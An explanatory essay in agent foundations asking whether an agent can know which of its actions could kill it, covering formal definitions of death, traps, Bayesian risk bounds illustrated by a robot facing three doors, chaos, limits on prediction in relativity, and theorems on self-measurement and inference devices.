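# Can an agent know which of its actions could kill it?

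## What would count as knowing which actions could kill you?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a mathematical idealisation. Agents learn much by trial and error, but they cannot learn from a fatal action because they do not survive it. An agent therefore has to judge which actions are lethal before trying them, while seeing only part of the world. Agent foundations, the branch of theory that studies idealised reasoners and decision-makers, includes the question of whether an agent can do this and how much of the world it would have to know.

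Much of the discussion goes back to a dispute about AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argued that such a learner might drop an anvil on its own head because it cannot predict its own death. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that if an agent explores thoroughly enough to become optimal in every computable world, then, under one assumption about its actual world, it will perish or become incapacitated with probability 1. How much either argument proves depends on what "death", "could" and "know" mean.

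### Agents, histories and possible worlds

At each time step, the agent picks an action, and the world returns an observation and, in many models, a reward, a number that measures how well things are going for the agent. The agent's history is everything it has done and observed so far. Its policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, given the history. Many machine learning experiments return the agent to the start after a failure, but the model that Cohen and colleagues use has no restarts.

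The world has laws and a state. The laws determine what follows from a given state and action, and they are the same on every occasion. The state is the arrangement of the world at a given moment, including the parts the agent cannot see. A possible world is a complete pair of laws and state that the agent's history has not ruled out. An agent can also give each possible world a prior probability, before taking its history into account, and then use Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior probability. It multiplies each world's prior by the probability, in that world, of the observations it received, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A world's probability drops to zero only if the agent observes something that could not have happened there.

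Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with three doors. One opens onto a shaft, and the other two open onto ordinary rooms. It is a law that a fall wrecks robots of this make, and the position of the shaft is part of the state. If the robot knows the laws but hasn't seen behind any of the doors, three possible worlds remain, one for each position of the shaft.

### Three definitions of death

The plainest formal definition is that observations stop. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a policy takes as its input a history ending in an observation, so when no observation arrives the agent has nothing to act on and the exchange halts. They model this by letting the probabilities of the next observation sum to less than 1. If h is the history, a the action just taken and ν(e | h, a) the probability that the agent next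 receives the observation and reward e, then the probability of death at that step is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a),

where the sum runs over every e. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the agent has a 3% chance of dying on that step.

Another definition treats death as a state that the agent can never leave, where it receives the same observation and zero reward at every step. Martin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the definition in which observations stop, for any agent that maximises expected reward. They take a world in which observations can stop and move the missing probability onto a new "death" observation with reward zero. This adds only zeros to the expected total reward, so every policy keeps the same value.

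The proof also shows that an agent whose observations can stop behaves as if being dead were worth zero, which is a bad outcome only when life brings positive rewards. If all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its world and maximises reward will choose an action that is certain to kill it whenever one is available.

Under a third definition, which Cohen and colleagues mention alongside the zero-reward one, the agent is dead when its actions no longer affect its future observations and rewards. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same kind of terminal state, in which the agent's sensors, policy and actuators no longer function and it stays in that state whatever action it takes.

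An agent can be dead under one definition and alive under another. A paralysed robot with a working camera is dead if death means that actions have no effect, but not if it means that observations stop. A robot that can move freely but will never earn another reward is dead only under the zero-reward definition. Cohen and colleagues add the case of an agent that arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops responding. On some theories of personal identity, that agent has not died. They therefore leave destruction undefined in their theorem, which holds for any event substituted for it.

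Treating death as one more state of the world also faces a physical objection. In some models, agents seek long-run entropy, a measure of variety, and avoid death because it is represented as a frozen state with no variety. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) objects that a real death dissolves the boundary between the agent and its surroundings and so raises entropy. These agents should then find death attractive, unless they start out with a distinction between themselves and everything else. The objection matters most for an embedded agent, one that is a physical part of the world it reasons about. For most purposes, it is enough to use the definition these models share, that death is the permanent end of the agent's ability to observe and act.

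### Traps, and actions that kill late

A trap is a state from which the agent can never regain the options it had before. Death is the extreme case, but a robot is also trapped if it enters a room and the door locks behind it. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning from demonstrations, defines a trap relative to a goal, as a set of states that contains no goal state and that the agent will remain in with probability 1 whatever it does. A world without traps is ergodic, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, assumes ergodic worlds. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption rules out danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake.

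Because of traps, an action can be lethal long before the agent dies. In robotics, an "inevitable collision state" is one from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually ends in a collision. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (Lim, Achermann and colleagues, 2024) studies small drones in the Swiss Alps. The drones in its evaluation could not turn in a circle with a radius of less than about 67 metres or climb at more than 8.6 degrees. Suppose such a drone turns into a valley whose floor rises more steeply than it can climb and whose walls leave it no room to turn back. The turn was the lethal action, because the drone will now hit the ground whatever the operator does, even though it is still flying normally.

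To show that a state is doomed under this definition, one has to rule out every path from it over an unlimited future. Usefully, one path is enough to show that it is safe. Lim and colleagues use circular paths, because a plane that can fly one lap over fixed terrain without a collision can keep repeating it.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues call a patient's condition a dead-end if death follows with probability 1 under every possible later treatment. They trained neural networks on past intensive-care records of patients with sepsis and estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had lowered their chances of survival, some of them as much as 24 hours before death. No trial has confirmed these estimates. They first tried the method in a small maze, where an agent that has entered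 a dead-end may go on choosing actions for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate".

A lethal action is one that, in the actual world, leads to death, or to a state where death is unavoidable, with at least a stated probability within a stated time. Both the probability and the time limit are necessary. Without a time limit, almost any action by a mortal agent would count as lethal, because the agent eventually dies.

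### Two senses of "could kill"

The sentence "this door could kill the robot" can describe a real chance in the actual world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 and is harmless. The other gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the world ends for the agent with probability 1/2 before it receives the reward. If each step counts half as much as the one before, starting at 1/2, repeating the harmless action forever is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1, and repeating the perilous one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …), which is 2/3. An agent that knows all this still faces an even chance of death each time it picks the perilous action, and studying the world further would not change that chance.

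The same sentence can also mean that the agent has not ruled out that the action is lethal. Before it looks, the robot in the corridor gives each door a 1/3 probability of being lethal. One door is certain to kill it and the other two never will, so the fraction describes the robot's information rather than any door's chance of killing it, and a glance through a keyhole would change it. An action is possibly lethal in this sense if it is lethal in at least one possible world.

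The two senses are easy to confuse even in the mathematics. An ideal learner like AIXI mixes the predictions of a vast number of programs, some of which eventually stop producing predictions. No algorithm can weed these out in advance, so the mixed probabilities for the next observation may add up to only 0.8, for example. Martin and colleagues would read this as a 20% chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing 0.2 as total ignorance, which one could distribute in any way over the possible next observations. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying.

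Correct observations never rule out the actual world, so every lethal action is also possibly lethal. An agent can lose this protection by considering too few worlds. If it never considered that a door might open onto a shaft, it may find every door safe in all the worlds it does consider.

### Three standards of knowledge

The strictest standard requires an action to be safe in every possible world, so a single exception, however improbable, is enough to fail it. If the agent can assume nothing about the laws of its world, no action meets this standard, because for any history and any action, we can describe a world with that history where taking the action next kills the agent.

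A slightly weaker standard is that the probability of death is exactly zero. Suppose a dial has one lethal setting somewhere on a continuous scale, and every position is equally likely. Each setting has probability zero of being the lethal one, yet for each there is a possible world in which it kills. The two standards become equivalent when the agent has only finitely many possible worlds to consider and gives each of them some probability, because a lethal outcome with positive probability in any of them makes the total positive. By Bayes' rule, each of these worlds then keeps some probability, however small, until an observation contradicts it, so evidence that only makes the lethal worlds less likely can't bring the probability of death to zero.

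Most practical work uses a third standard, that the probability of death is below a stated bound. Fatemi and colleagues compute, for each treatment, the minimum probability of a bad outcome, which assumes that doctors make the best possible choices from then on. An action that is safe under this assumption can still kill an agent that chooses badly afterward, such as a robot that goes through a door onto a narrow ledge and keeps rolling instead of stopping at once. Under their rule, the more likely a treatment is to lead to death or to a dead-end, the less often a policy should choose it. If that probability is at least 80%, the policy should choose the treatment at most 20% of the time.

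A bound on the risk of death from each action is also much weaker than a bound on that risk over a lifetime. An agent that runs a risk ε at every step survives n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 1% a step, it has about a 37% chance of lasting 100 steps and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 1,000. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), on robots that learn without resets, states that if the risk of entering an irreversible state of any kind never falls below some fixed positive number per step, the chance of having avoided all such states shrinks to zero. To keep the lifetime risk small, the risk per step has to shrink over time. If the first action carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 and each later action carries half the risk of the one before, the total never exceeds 2 in 1,000.

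### The three doors

Suppose the shaft is behind door 2, and doors 1 and 3 lead to carpeted rooms. When the robot does not know the laws, it considers two possible sets. Under the first, which is the true one, falls wreck robots and carpets are harmless. Under the second, falls are harmless and the static charge from a carpet is fatal. The robot gives the first set a probability of 9/10 and the second 1/10. When it does not know the state, it treats the three positions of the shaft as equally likely under either set of laws. The results for door 1 are as follows.

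| Laws | State | Possible worlds | Probability that door 1 kills | Safe in every possible world? | Below 1 in 5? | Below 1 in 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | known | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| known | unknown | 3 | 1/3 | no | no | yes |
| unknown | known | 2 | 1/10 | no | yes | yes |
| unknown | unknown | 6 | 11/30 | no | no | yes |

The 11/30 is the sum of two probabilities: that falls are deadly and the shaft is behind door 1 (9/10 × 1/3), and that carpets are deadly and the shaft is elsewhere (1/10 × 2/3). A column for "exactly zero" would repeat the one for "safe in every possible world", since there are only a few worlds and each has a probability above zero.

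Door 1 is harmless in the actual world in all four rows, which differ only in the robot's information. A robot that knows everything can judge the door safe by any standard. A robot that knows the laws but not the state can do so only if it accepts a risk as high as one in three, and the same reasoning would lead it to judge door 2 safe, which would wreck it. The robot that knows the state but has doubts about the laws does better, but only because its doubts are mild. If it gave the two sets of laws equal probability, its estimated risk for door 1 would be 1/2, above both bounds.

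So whether an agent can know which of its actions could kill it depends on what "could" means. If it means possibly lethal, the robot that knows least can easily list those actions, and its list is the longest because it includes all three doors. If it means lethal in the actual world, the robot needs to know that falls wreck it and that the shaft is behind door 2, or to have enough evidence for both to satisfy whatever bound it has set. Waiting in the corridor is also an action, and whether it is safe depends on the same laws and the same state.

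## Is it enough to know the laws, or must the agent know the state too?

If the robot in the corridor knows only the laws, its risk at door 1 is 1 in 3, and only information about the state can change that.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every item at one moment, so nothing in the future was uncertain to it. *Philosophical problems of space-time theories* (2011) traces a common confusion between determinism and predictability to this passage. Determinism is a claim about the world, while predictability is a property of our theories about it. The present state of the world can therefore determine that a robot will die even if the robot has no way to predict it.

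### A sensor at the door

Suppose the robot has a depth sensor that reports "floor" or "shaft" and is right 90% of the time, whichever is there. The robot points it at door 1 and gets "floor". Either the shaft is behind door 1 and the sensor is wrong, which has probability 1/3 × 1/10 = 1/30, or the shaft is elsewhere and the sensor is right, which has probability 2/3 × 9/10 = 18/30. By Bayes' rule,

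P(shaft behind door 1 | "floor") = (1/30) / (1/30 + 18/30) = 1/19 ≈ 5.3%.

The risk at each of the other two doors rises from 33% to 47%, because the shaft has to be somewhere.

Each further independent reading of "floor" divides the odds of a shaft behind door 1 by nine. The odds start at 1 to 2, and after three readings they are 1 to 1,458, a risk of about 0.07%. Six readings bring the risk just below one in a million. A robot that accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 can therefore go through the door after three readings. But no number of readings brings the risk to zero, so a robot that insists on safety in every possible world will stay in the corridor however many it takes.

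These figures depend on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that one sensor in ten has crossed wires and is always wrong, while the other nine are always right. The first reading still lowers the risk to 5.3%, but the second and third add nothing, because a bad sensor would repeat its mistake. So the robot needs to know how sensors of this type fail, which is part of the laws. Knowing whether its own sensor is bad, which is part of the state, would also help.

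### Seeing a drop without knowing what it does

In the reverse case, the door is open and the robot can see a 3-metre drop, but it doesn't know whether it would survive the fall. Seeing the drop more clearly would not help. With basic physics, it could work out that it would land at about 7.7 metres per second if air resistance is negligible, but it would also have to know what a landing at that speed does to its casing.

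The robot could find out whether it would survive a 3-metre drop by jumping, but the fall might destroy it. It could also watch another robot fall. If all robots of this make are equally sturdy, one wreck shows that a 3-metre drop onto a similar floor would destroy any of them. The main advantage of knowing laws is that they apply to new occasions, and an agent can learn them from what happens to others.

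Knowledge of the state does not carry over in this way. Finding a floor behind door 1 tells the robot nothing about door 1 in the next building, and even in this corridor the knowledge goes out of date. Suppose that each night there is a 1% chance that builders close the shaft and open a new one behind one of the three doors, chosen at random. If the robot was certain at the start that door 1 was safe, the risk there after n nights is

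(1 − 0.99ⁿ) / 3.

That risk is about 9% after 30 nights and 32% after a year, which is almost as bad as never having looked. The robot has to keep checking, but if it knows how often the builders come, it can calculate how often to check. To keep the risk at door 1 below 1%, it has to look again every three nights.

### Small errors that grow

Even an agent that has just measured the state very accurately may be unable to tell where that state leads. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states drift apart at a roughly exponential rate. If they differ by δ₀ at the start, then after a time t they differ by about

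δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the gap grows. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest error the agent can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement extend the horizon only slightly. Suppose the error in a planet's position grows tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 1 kilometre today grows to a million kilometres in 60 million years. If astronomers measured the planet's position a thousand times more accurately, to within a metre, they would gain only another 30 million years.

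The solar system is chaotic, even though physicists know its laws about as well as they know any. According to *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), from the celestial mechanics institute at Paris Observatory (IMCCE), nobody can predict the planets' motion precisely for more than a few tens of millions of years. The astronomers Jacques Laskar and Mickael Gastineau therefore calculated more than 2,500 possible futures, each covering 5 billion years, roughly how long the Sun has left before it becomes a red giant. Each run took nearly four months of computing. The starting conditions differed slightly between runs, but all of them were consistent with the best available knowledge of the present solar system.

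In most of the runs, the planets' orbits stayed much as they are now. In about 1%, Mercury's orbit stretched so far that Mercury could collide with Venus or the Sun. Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy* describes several of these runs, including one in which Mercury hits Venus in about 1.76 billion years and another in which Mars passes within 800 kilometres of Earth in about 3.34 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau then ran 201 variations of the run with the near miss. Mars left the solar system in five of them. The other 196 ended in a collision within 100 million years, and in 48 of those, another planet hit Earth.

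Because of chaos, the astronomers could not give a yes or no, but they could still estimate a probability, provided that the spread of starting conditions fairly represents what they do not know about the present. The 48 collisions in 201 runs are not the chance that a planet will hit Earth, because all those runs branch off from one unusual future in 2,500. A crude estimate for this route to a collision is 1/2,500 × 48/201, or about 1 in 10,000. It could easily be wrong by a large factor because the 1 in 2,500 rests on a single run.

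Many dangers are not chaotic. A robot that rolls over the edge of a shaft will fall whether it crosses at the middle or a centimetre to the left. Chaos limits an agent only when the danger lies beyond its prediction horizon, and even then a wide enough margin may keep it safe without a detailed forecast.

### Signals that have not arrived

Relativity limits what an agent can know about the state, however good its instruments are. Nothing travels faster than light, so an agent can have information only about events in its past light cone, the region of space and time from which a signal could have reached it by now. Sunlight takes about eight minutes to reach Earth. If a burst of radiation left the Sun five minutes ago, it is already part of the state of the world, but nobody on Earth can have seen it yet. Because the radiation travels at the speed of light, no warning can reach Earth before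 it does.

Düztaş (2018) generalises the point in *Classical uncertainty in predicting the future*. He argues that in spacetimes where the complete state at one time determines everything that follows, an observer always lacks some of the data needed to predict a future event. The further ahead the event, the more data the observer lacks.

Geroch (1977) opens *Prediction in General Relativity* with an example from Newton's theory, which sets no limit on speed. In that theory, two rocket ships can bounce a mass back and forth between them faster and faster, so that they accelerate away from each other and escape to infinity in a finite time. The laws also permit the reverse, in which objects that were nowhere in space rush in from infinity. So even Laplace's intellect, knowing every force and every position, could fail to predict what happens next.

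The speed limit in relativity rules out such arrivals, at least in ordinary spacetimes. Take a ball of space one light-year in radius at one moment. For the next year, no signal from outside the ball can reach its centre, so the laws and the state of the ball together determine what happens there. But a report from the edge of the ball also takes a year to reach an agent at the centre, so by the time the agent has all the data, the year it wanted to predict is over. Geroch imagines an observer who sends out assistants to record a region of space and report back. When the last of them returns, the event the observer wanted to predict has already happened, and the observer can only make what Geroch calls a retrodiction.

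Geroch formalized this by defining an observer's domain of prediction. An event is in this domain if it is not yet in the observer's past, but every signal that could affect it must have passed through that past. In the flat spacetime of special relativity, this domain is empty for every observer at every moment.

An exception is possible if space is finite and closes on itself, like the surface of a sphere but with one more dimension. Light from every part of space can eventually reach the observer, who would then have a complete record of the state at some earlier time and could in principle calculate everything that follows. Geroch proved that an observer can predict events in its own future only in a closed universe of this kind. His example also seems to be a counterexample to Düztaş's claim, because there too, the complete state at one time determines the future.

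Even a complete record of a region might not be enough. Geroch points out that general relativity, as usually formulated, permits spacetimes with holes. If we delete a small ball from flat spacetime, the rest still satisfies the theory, and radiation can come out of the hole without any trace of it in a record of the earlier state. He suggested adding a rule that forbids holes. Krasnikov (2009), in *Even the Minkowski space is holed*, showed that Geroch's wording of the rule is too strong, because it forbids even flat spacetime.

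In *Is Prediction Possible in General Relativity?*, Manchak (2008) also requires that the observer be able to know that a prediction will hold. The prediction must therefore come out the same in every spacetime that contains an exact copy of everything the observer could have seen so far. Hardly any prediction meets this standard, because one can nearly always construct another spacetime with the same observable past and a hole just outside it. Only some events on the edge of the observer's past light cone remain predictable, and Manchak concludes that prediction is "essentially impossible" in general relativity.

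Pooling everyone's observations would not help. Malament, in *Observationally Indistinguishable Space-times*, notes that in a rapidly expanding universe an observer may only ever receive signals from a limited region, because distant galaxies recede too fast. Manchak (2025), in *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It*, describes a proof of a much stronger result. The proof starts with any spacetime in which no single event has the whole of spacetime in its past, and lists events whose pasts together cover all of it. It then links infinitely many copies of the spacetime in a chain of wormholes, placing each wormhole outside the past of one of the listed events. The chain is a different universe from the original, yet it contains an exact copy of every past light cone in the original. All possible observers in the original universe could combine everything they ever see and still not know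 which of the two they live in, even if they assume that the same laws hold everywhere, because the construction leaves the local laws unchanged.

McCoy (2015), in *Prediction in general relativity*, thinks these results have little to do with prediction as scientists practise it. Physicists count the slow turning of Mercury's orbit among general relativity's famous successful predictions, but it doesn't meet these definitions. He also argues that no observer could gather complete data even about its own past, because light scatters and information is lost, so scientists always have to fill the gaps by inference. If they can learn about the unseen parts of their past light cone this way, he sees no reason why they cannot also learn about what lies outside it. For example, the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, looks nearly the same in every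 direction, and McCoy thinks we can reasonably expect it to look the same in a thousand years.

McCoy's best argument is that Geroch and Manchak accept Einstein's equation on the evidence but refuse to accept conclusions about the unseen state on the same sort of evidence. Observation does not prove that the equation will hold tomorrow, any more than it proves that there is no hole in spacetime just out of sight. Some philosophers hold that induction is more secure for laws than for starting conditions, but McCoy finds no decisive reason to agree. Manchak's answer to proposals of this kind is that we see only a tiny fraction of the universe, so generalising from it to the whole is suspect. He borrows the cosmologist George Ellis's example of an ant on a Sahara dune that concludes the whole world is made of sand.

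The two sides partly mean different things by "prediction". *Is Black Hole Evaporation Prediction Friendly?* (2026) notes that much of the philosophy of physics follows Geroch and Manchak in tying prediction to what an observer could have seen, but the paper instead adopts a meaning used by Stephen Hawking. The two sides also apply different standards of knowledge. Manchak's theorem uses the standard that a claim must hold in every possible world, and by that standard it is hard to fault. McCoy asks for well-supported beliefs that might be wrong, as does an agent with a bound on its risk. Such an agent has little reason to guard against a hole opening in spacetime. It has more reason to guard against bursts of radiation from the Sun, because they do happen and people can estimate how often, although nobody can see one before it arrives.

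### Can a law be part of the state?

So far, the laws and the state have been two separate things for an agent to know. A standard construction in reinforcement learning turns unknown laws into an unknown part of the state. Write s for the ordinary state, a for the action and θ for the laws, which the agent does not know. The probability of the next state s′ is P(s′ | s, a, θ). Now define a larger state as the pair (s, θ), and add the rule that θ never changes:

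P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = P(s′ | s, a, θ) if θ′ = θ, and 0 otherwise.

The agent knows this rule, so in the rewritten problem it knows all the laws. It is uncertain only about the state, one part of which, θ, stays hidden and never changes. The rewritten problem is a Bayes-adaptive decision process. The agent updates its probabilities for θ by Bayes' rule as it observes more, just as it does for the position of the shaft. When it plans, it can also take into account what it would learn from each action.

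The robot that is unsure of both the laws and the position of the shaft faces two possible sets of laws and three possible states. These can be treated as one set of laws with six possible states, and the risk at door 1 is 11/30 either way. The distinction between laws and state makes no difference if only the probability of death matters.

Even after the rewriting, some things stay the same and others change. The hidden θ is the same in every corridor the robot will ever enter, so an observation anywhere can teach it something lasting about θ. The position of the shaft varies from one corridor to the next and can change overnight. This is why knowledge of laws carries over, though the difference between laws and state is a matter of degree. If a robot spends its whole life in a building that nobody ever alters, it can rely on the position of the shaft as it would on a law.

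Whether something counts as a law or as part of the state also depends on how detailed the description is. To a forager, "this berry is poisonous" is a law. It applies to every berry of that kind, so the forager needs to learn it only once, and it is safer to learn it from someone else. A chemist would treat it as a fact about the state, that these berries contain a certain compound. The chemist's laws describe what that compound does in a human body, and they would be the same if the plant had never existed.

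The forager's law holds only while the facts it depends on stay the same. "Potatoes are safe to eat" fails for a potato left in the light, which turns green and builds up solanine, a poison. Similarly, "A 3-metre fall wrecks robots of this make" depends on how the casing was built, and stops being true of a robot whose owner has reinforced the casing. So an agent can rely on laws at its own level without knowing the physics beneath them, but it is then relying on some part of the state not changing, often without having checked.

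### Knowing where you are

Even an agent that knew the laws and the complete state might not know which of its actions is lethal. Suppose a building has three corridors that look identical, with the shaft behind door 1 in one, door 2 in another and door 3 in the third. The robot has a perfect map of the building and wakes up in one of the corridors. Only one combination of laws and state is possible, but the risk at door 1 is still 1 in 3 because the robot does not know which corridor it is in. To work out which actions could be lethal, an agent has to consider every place it might be as well as every way the world might be.

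The same problem can arise on the scale of the universe. McCoy points out that a spacetime may contain more than one copy of everything an observer has seen, in which case the observer can't tell which copy is its own past.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of everything is incomplete until it locates the observer. He says a complete theory must specify the initial conditions, the rule by which the state evolves, the observer's location, any random noise and the observer's powers of perception. His extreme example is the endless string formed by writing the counting numbers in binary one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). The string contains every finite pattern of digits, including a complete digital record of our universe, if the universe is finite and has such a record. A very short program can generate the string, so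 it looks like a simple theory of everything. But to predict anything with it, we would have to say where in the string our universe begins, and that takes about as much information as writing out the whole record.

Hutter therefore proposes to judge theories by their total length, measured in bits. If i is the initial conditions, e the rule of evolution and l the observer's location, the best theory that fits the observations is the one with the smallest

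Length(i) + Length(e) + Length(l).

In a universe like ours, specifying a person's location takes far fewer bits than specifying the laws of physics. Hutter estimates that there have been about 3 × 10²² stars, so it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits pick out Earth among eight planets, and 33 more pick out one person among 7 billion, which makes 111 bits in total. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest possible version might be a tenth of that.

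Discussion of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that treats an agent as a program the physical universe may or may not be running, gives a different order. There the state takes the most information to describe, followed by the agent's place in the world, and the laws probably take the least. The agent's place takes more on this view because its description must include "bridge rules", which translate the quantities of fundamental physics into the pixels of the agent's camera and its motor commands back into physics. Hutter's 111 bits leave these rules out, since he sets the observer's powers of perception aside when he makes the estimate. The bits pick one person from a numbered list, but someone would first have to write a program that can recognise a person in the raw physics. The two orderings therefore don't measure quite the same thing, and both are rough guesses.

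An agent that only wants to survive the next few minutes needs very little of this information. It doesn't have to know the state of distant galaxies, or even of the next building. But the amount of information an agent lacks is a poor guide to the danger it is in. The robot in the three identical corridors lacks only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, but it can't get them from details that are the same in all three. It needs to find something that differs between the corridors, such as a number on the wall.

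## Could an agent inside the world know all of it and work out what follows?

An agent that knew the laws, the complete state and its own location would have nothing left to observe. But it would still have to store all this knowledge and calculate which actions would kill it. Mathematicians and physicists have proved limits on both steps that would hold even in a world without chaos where signals arrived instantly.

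### Storing a description of the world

A memory of N bits has at most 2^N states. If two states of the world leave an agent's memory in the same state, the agent cannot tell them apart, so it can distinguish at most 2^N states of the world. But the world also includes everything outside the memory. If that takes M bits to describe and every combination can occur, the world has 2^(N+M) possible states, and each state of the memory is compatible with 2^M of them.

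Any real agent can record only a tiny fraction of what there is to know about its world. A gram of water contains about 3.3 × 10²² molecules. Recording one bit about each would fill about four billion one-terabyte drives, and those drives contain far more than a gram of matter.

The argument also applies when an agent has more than enough memory to describe everything else in its world. Suppose a robot has ten bits of memory, and the only other things in its world are three doors, each of which may have a shaft behind it. The robot needs only three bits to record which doors have shafts, but the record may be wrong. A robot that looked properly and recorded "no shafts" is in the same internal state as one that recorded "no shafts" because its sensor failed. Only a law that guarantees correct records could rule out this mistake, and the robot would have to know that the law holds.

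Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether or not chance affects how it changes. In outline, the proof runs as follows.

1. The observer is part of the whole system, so each state of the whole determines a state of the observer. Call this the restriction of the whole state to the observer.
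2. Whatever the observer can conclude at a given moment depends only on its own state at that moment.
3. The whole includes something that can vary while the observer stays the same. At least two different states of the whole therefore have the same restriction.
4. The observer draws the same conclusion in both, so it can't tell which of the two is the actual one.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. In the classical case, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains this step by pointing out that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary, than the system that contains it.

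An observer outside the system does not face this obstacle. In quantum mechanics, a measurement can leave the measuring device correlated with the object it measured. *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* (Mayburov, 2004) describes a quantity that reveals these correlations. An outside observer can measure it on the device and the object together, but the device itself cannot. Breuer had already reached the same conclusion from his theorem.

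An outsider could also check the robot's list of shafts. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* argues that a detector never measures the outside world directly, only changes in its own state, and so cannot establish that its observation was perfect. A second observer could establish this about the first, but a third would then have to check the second's observations, and so on without end.

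### Questions a predictor must get wrong

Breuer's theorem guarantees that some states look the same to an agent inside the world, but it does not identify a question that the agent will get wrong. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) shows how to construct such a question for any device that predicts, observes or remembers.

Let U be the set of all complete courses that the universe could take under its laws, from beginning to end, and let u be one of them. An "inference device" is a pair of functions on U. The setup X(u) describes how someone has configured the device, including the question they have put to it. The conclusion Y(u) is the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one u. Now let Γ(u) be some feature of the universe, such as which door hides the shaft. The device "weakly infers" Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, there is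 a setup x such that in every u with X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 if and only if Γ(u) = γ.

In other words, for each of doors 1, 2 and 3, someone can set up the device to answer "Is the shaft behind this door?" and be sure the answer is correct. The definition does not mention time, so it covers memories of the past as well as forecasts.

Wolpert proves that no device can infer every yes-or-no feature of the universe. For example, a device cannot infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that correctly answers "Will this device's conclusion be no?" The answer is itself the device's conclusion, so both yes and no would be wrong.

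The question can also be about something far away and much later. Suppose a computer shows its prediction on a display at noon. Let H be the set of states that the universe could be in a year later, according to the laws, if the display reads "yes" at noon. The computer is asked to predict at noon whether the universe will be outside H in a year's time. Either answer is wrong, because the universe will be in H if the display reads "yes" and outside H if it reads "no". More computing time doesn't help, and neither does writing the correct answer into the program beforehand. Wolpert concludes that "in a limited sense" Laplace was wrong, even about a deterministic universe.

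An engineer could build a door whose danger depends on the robot's own verdict about it. Suppose the robot shows its verdict on door 1 with a lamp, green for safe and red for lethal, and the floor behind the door opens exactly when the lamp is green. Either verdict is then wrong, even if the robot knows the wiring perfectly, because green opens the floor and red keeps it closed. Accepting a small risk of error doesn't help, since either verdict is certain to be wrong. But if the lamp can also stay off, the robot can decline to give a verdict and stay out of the room.

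*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), a later paper on the same theory, points out that the impossibility results hold even though inference devices cannot refer to themselves. A device only has to be part of the universe it answers questions about.

A second robot that watched the wiring could predict the floor correctly. However, Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if they are "distinguishable", meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose the devices are called Ann and Bob. If Ann can infer Bob's conclusions, she has a setup for the question "Will Bob answer yes?", in which her answer always matches his, and another for "Will Bob answer no?", in which her answer is always the opposite. If Bob can infer Ann's conclusions, he has two such setups as well.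 Because the devices are distinguishable, Ann could be in her always-opposite setup while Bob is in his always-matching one, but then their answers would have to be both different and the same, which is impossible. Therefore, in any group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others.

### How much an agent can leave out

Describing a world with regularities may take far fewer bits than its size suggests. A grain of salt contains a huge number of atoms, but they repeat one small pattern, so a description needs only the pattern, the shape of the grain and a list of its flaws. Few of all the possible arrangements can be described so briefly. Fewer than one in 500 strings of bits has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer descriptions that short than there are strings.

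Our world need not be typical, though. Its laws may be short, as Hutter guessed, and if its initial state was simple too, a small program could generate everything that has happened. The agent could then store that program as a complete description of the world, but to learn anything about door 1, it might have to run the program through the history of the universe up to the building of the corridor, which would be an enormous calculation.

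Another reply concerns self-knowledge. An agent's complete picture of the world would have to include the agent itself, but this doesn't require an endless series of pictures within pictures, because a computer program can describe itself completely. The program can consist of a passage of text and instructions to print that passage twice, once as instructions and once in quotation marks. With the right passage, it prints its own complete code. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that agents face as parts of their own world, uses this technique in an example where the agent and its universe each have access to the other's code. But a robot that knows all of its own code still doesn't know whether its sensor misread the door. Breuer's indistinguishable states can differ in things outside the observer, and self-description adds no information about those.

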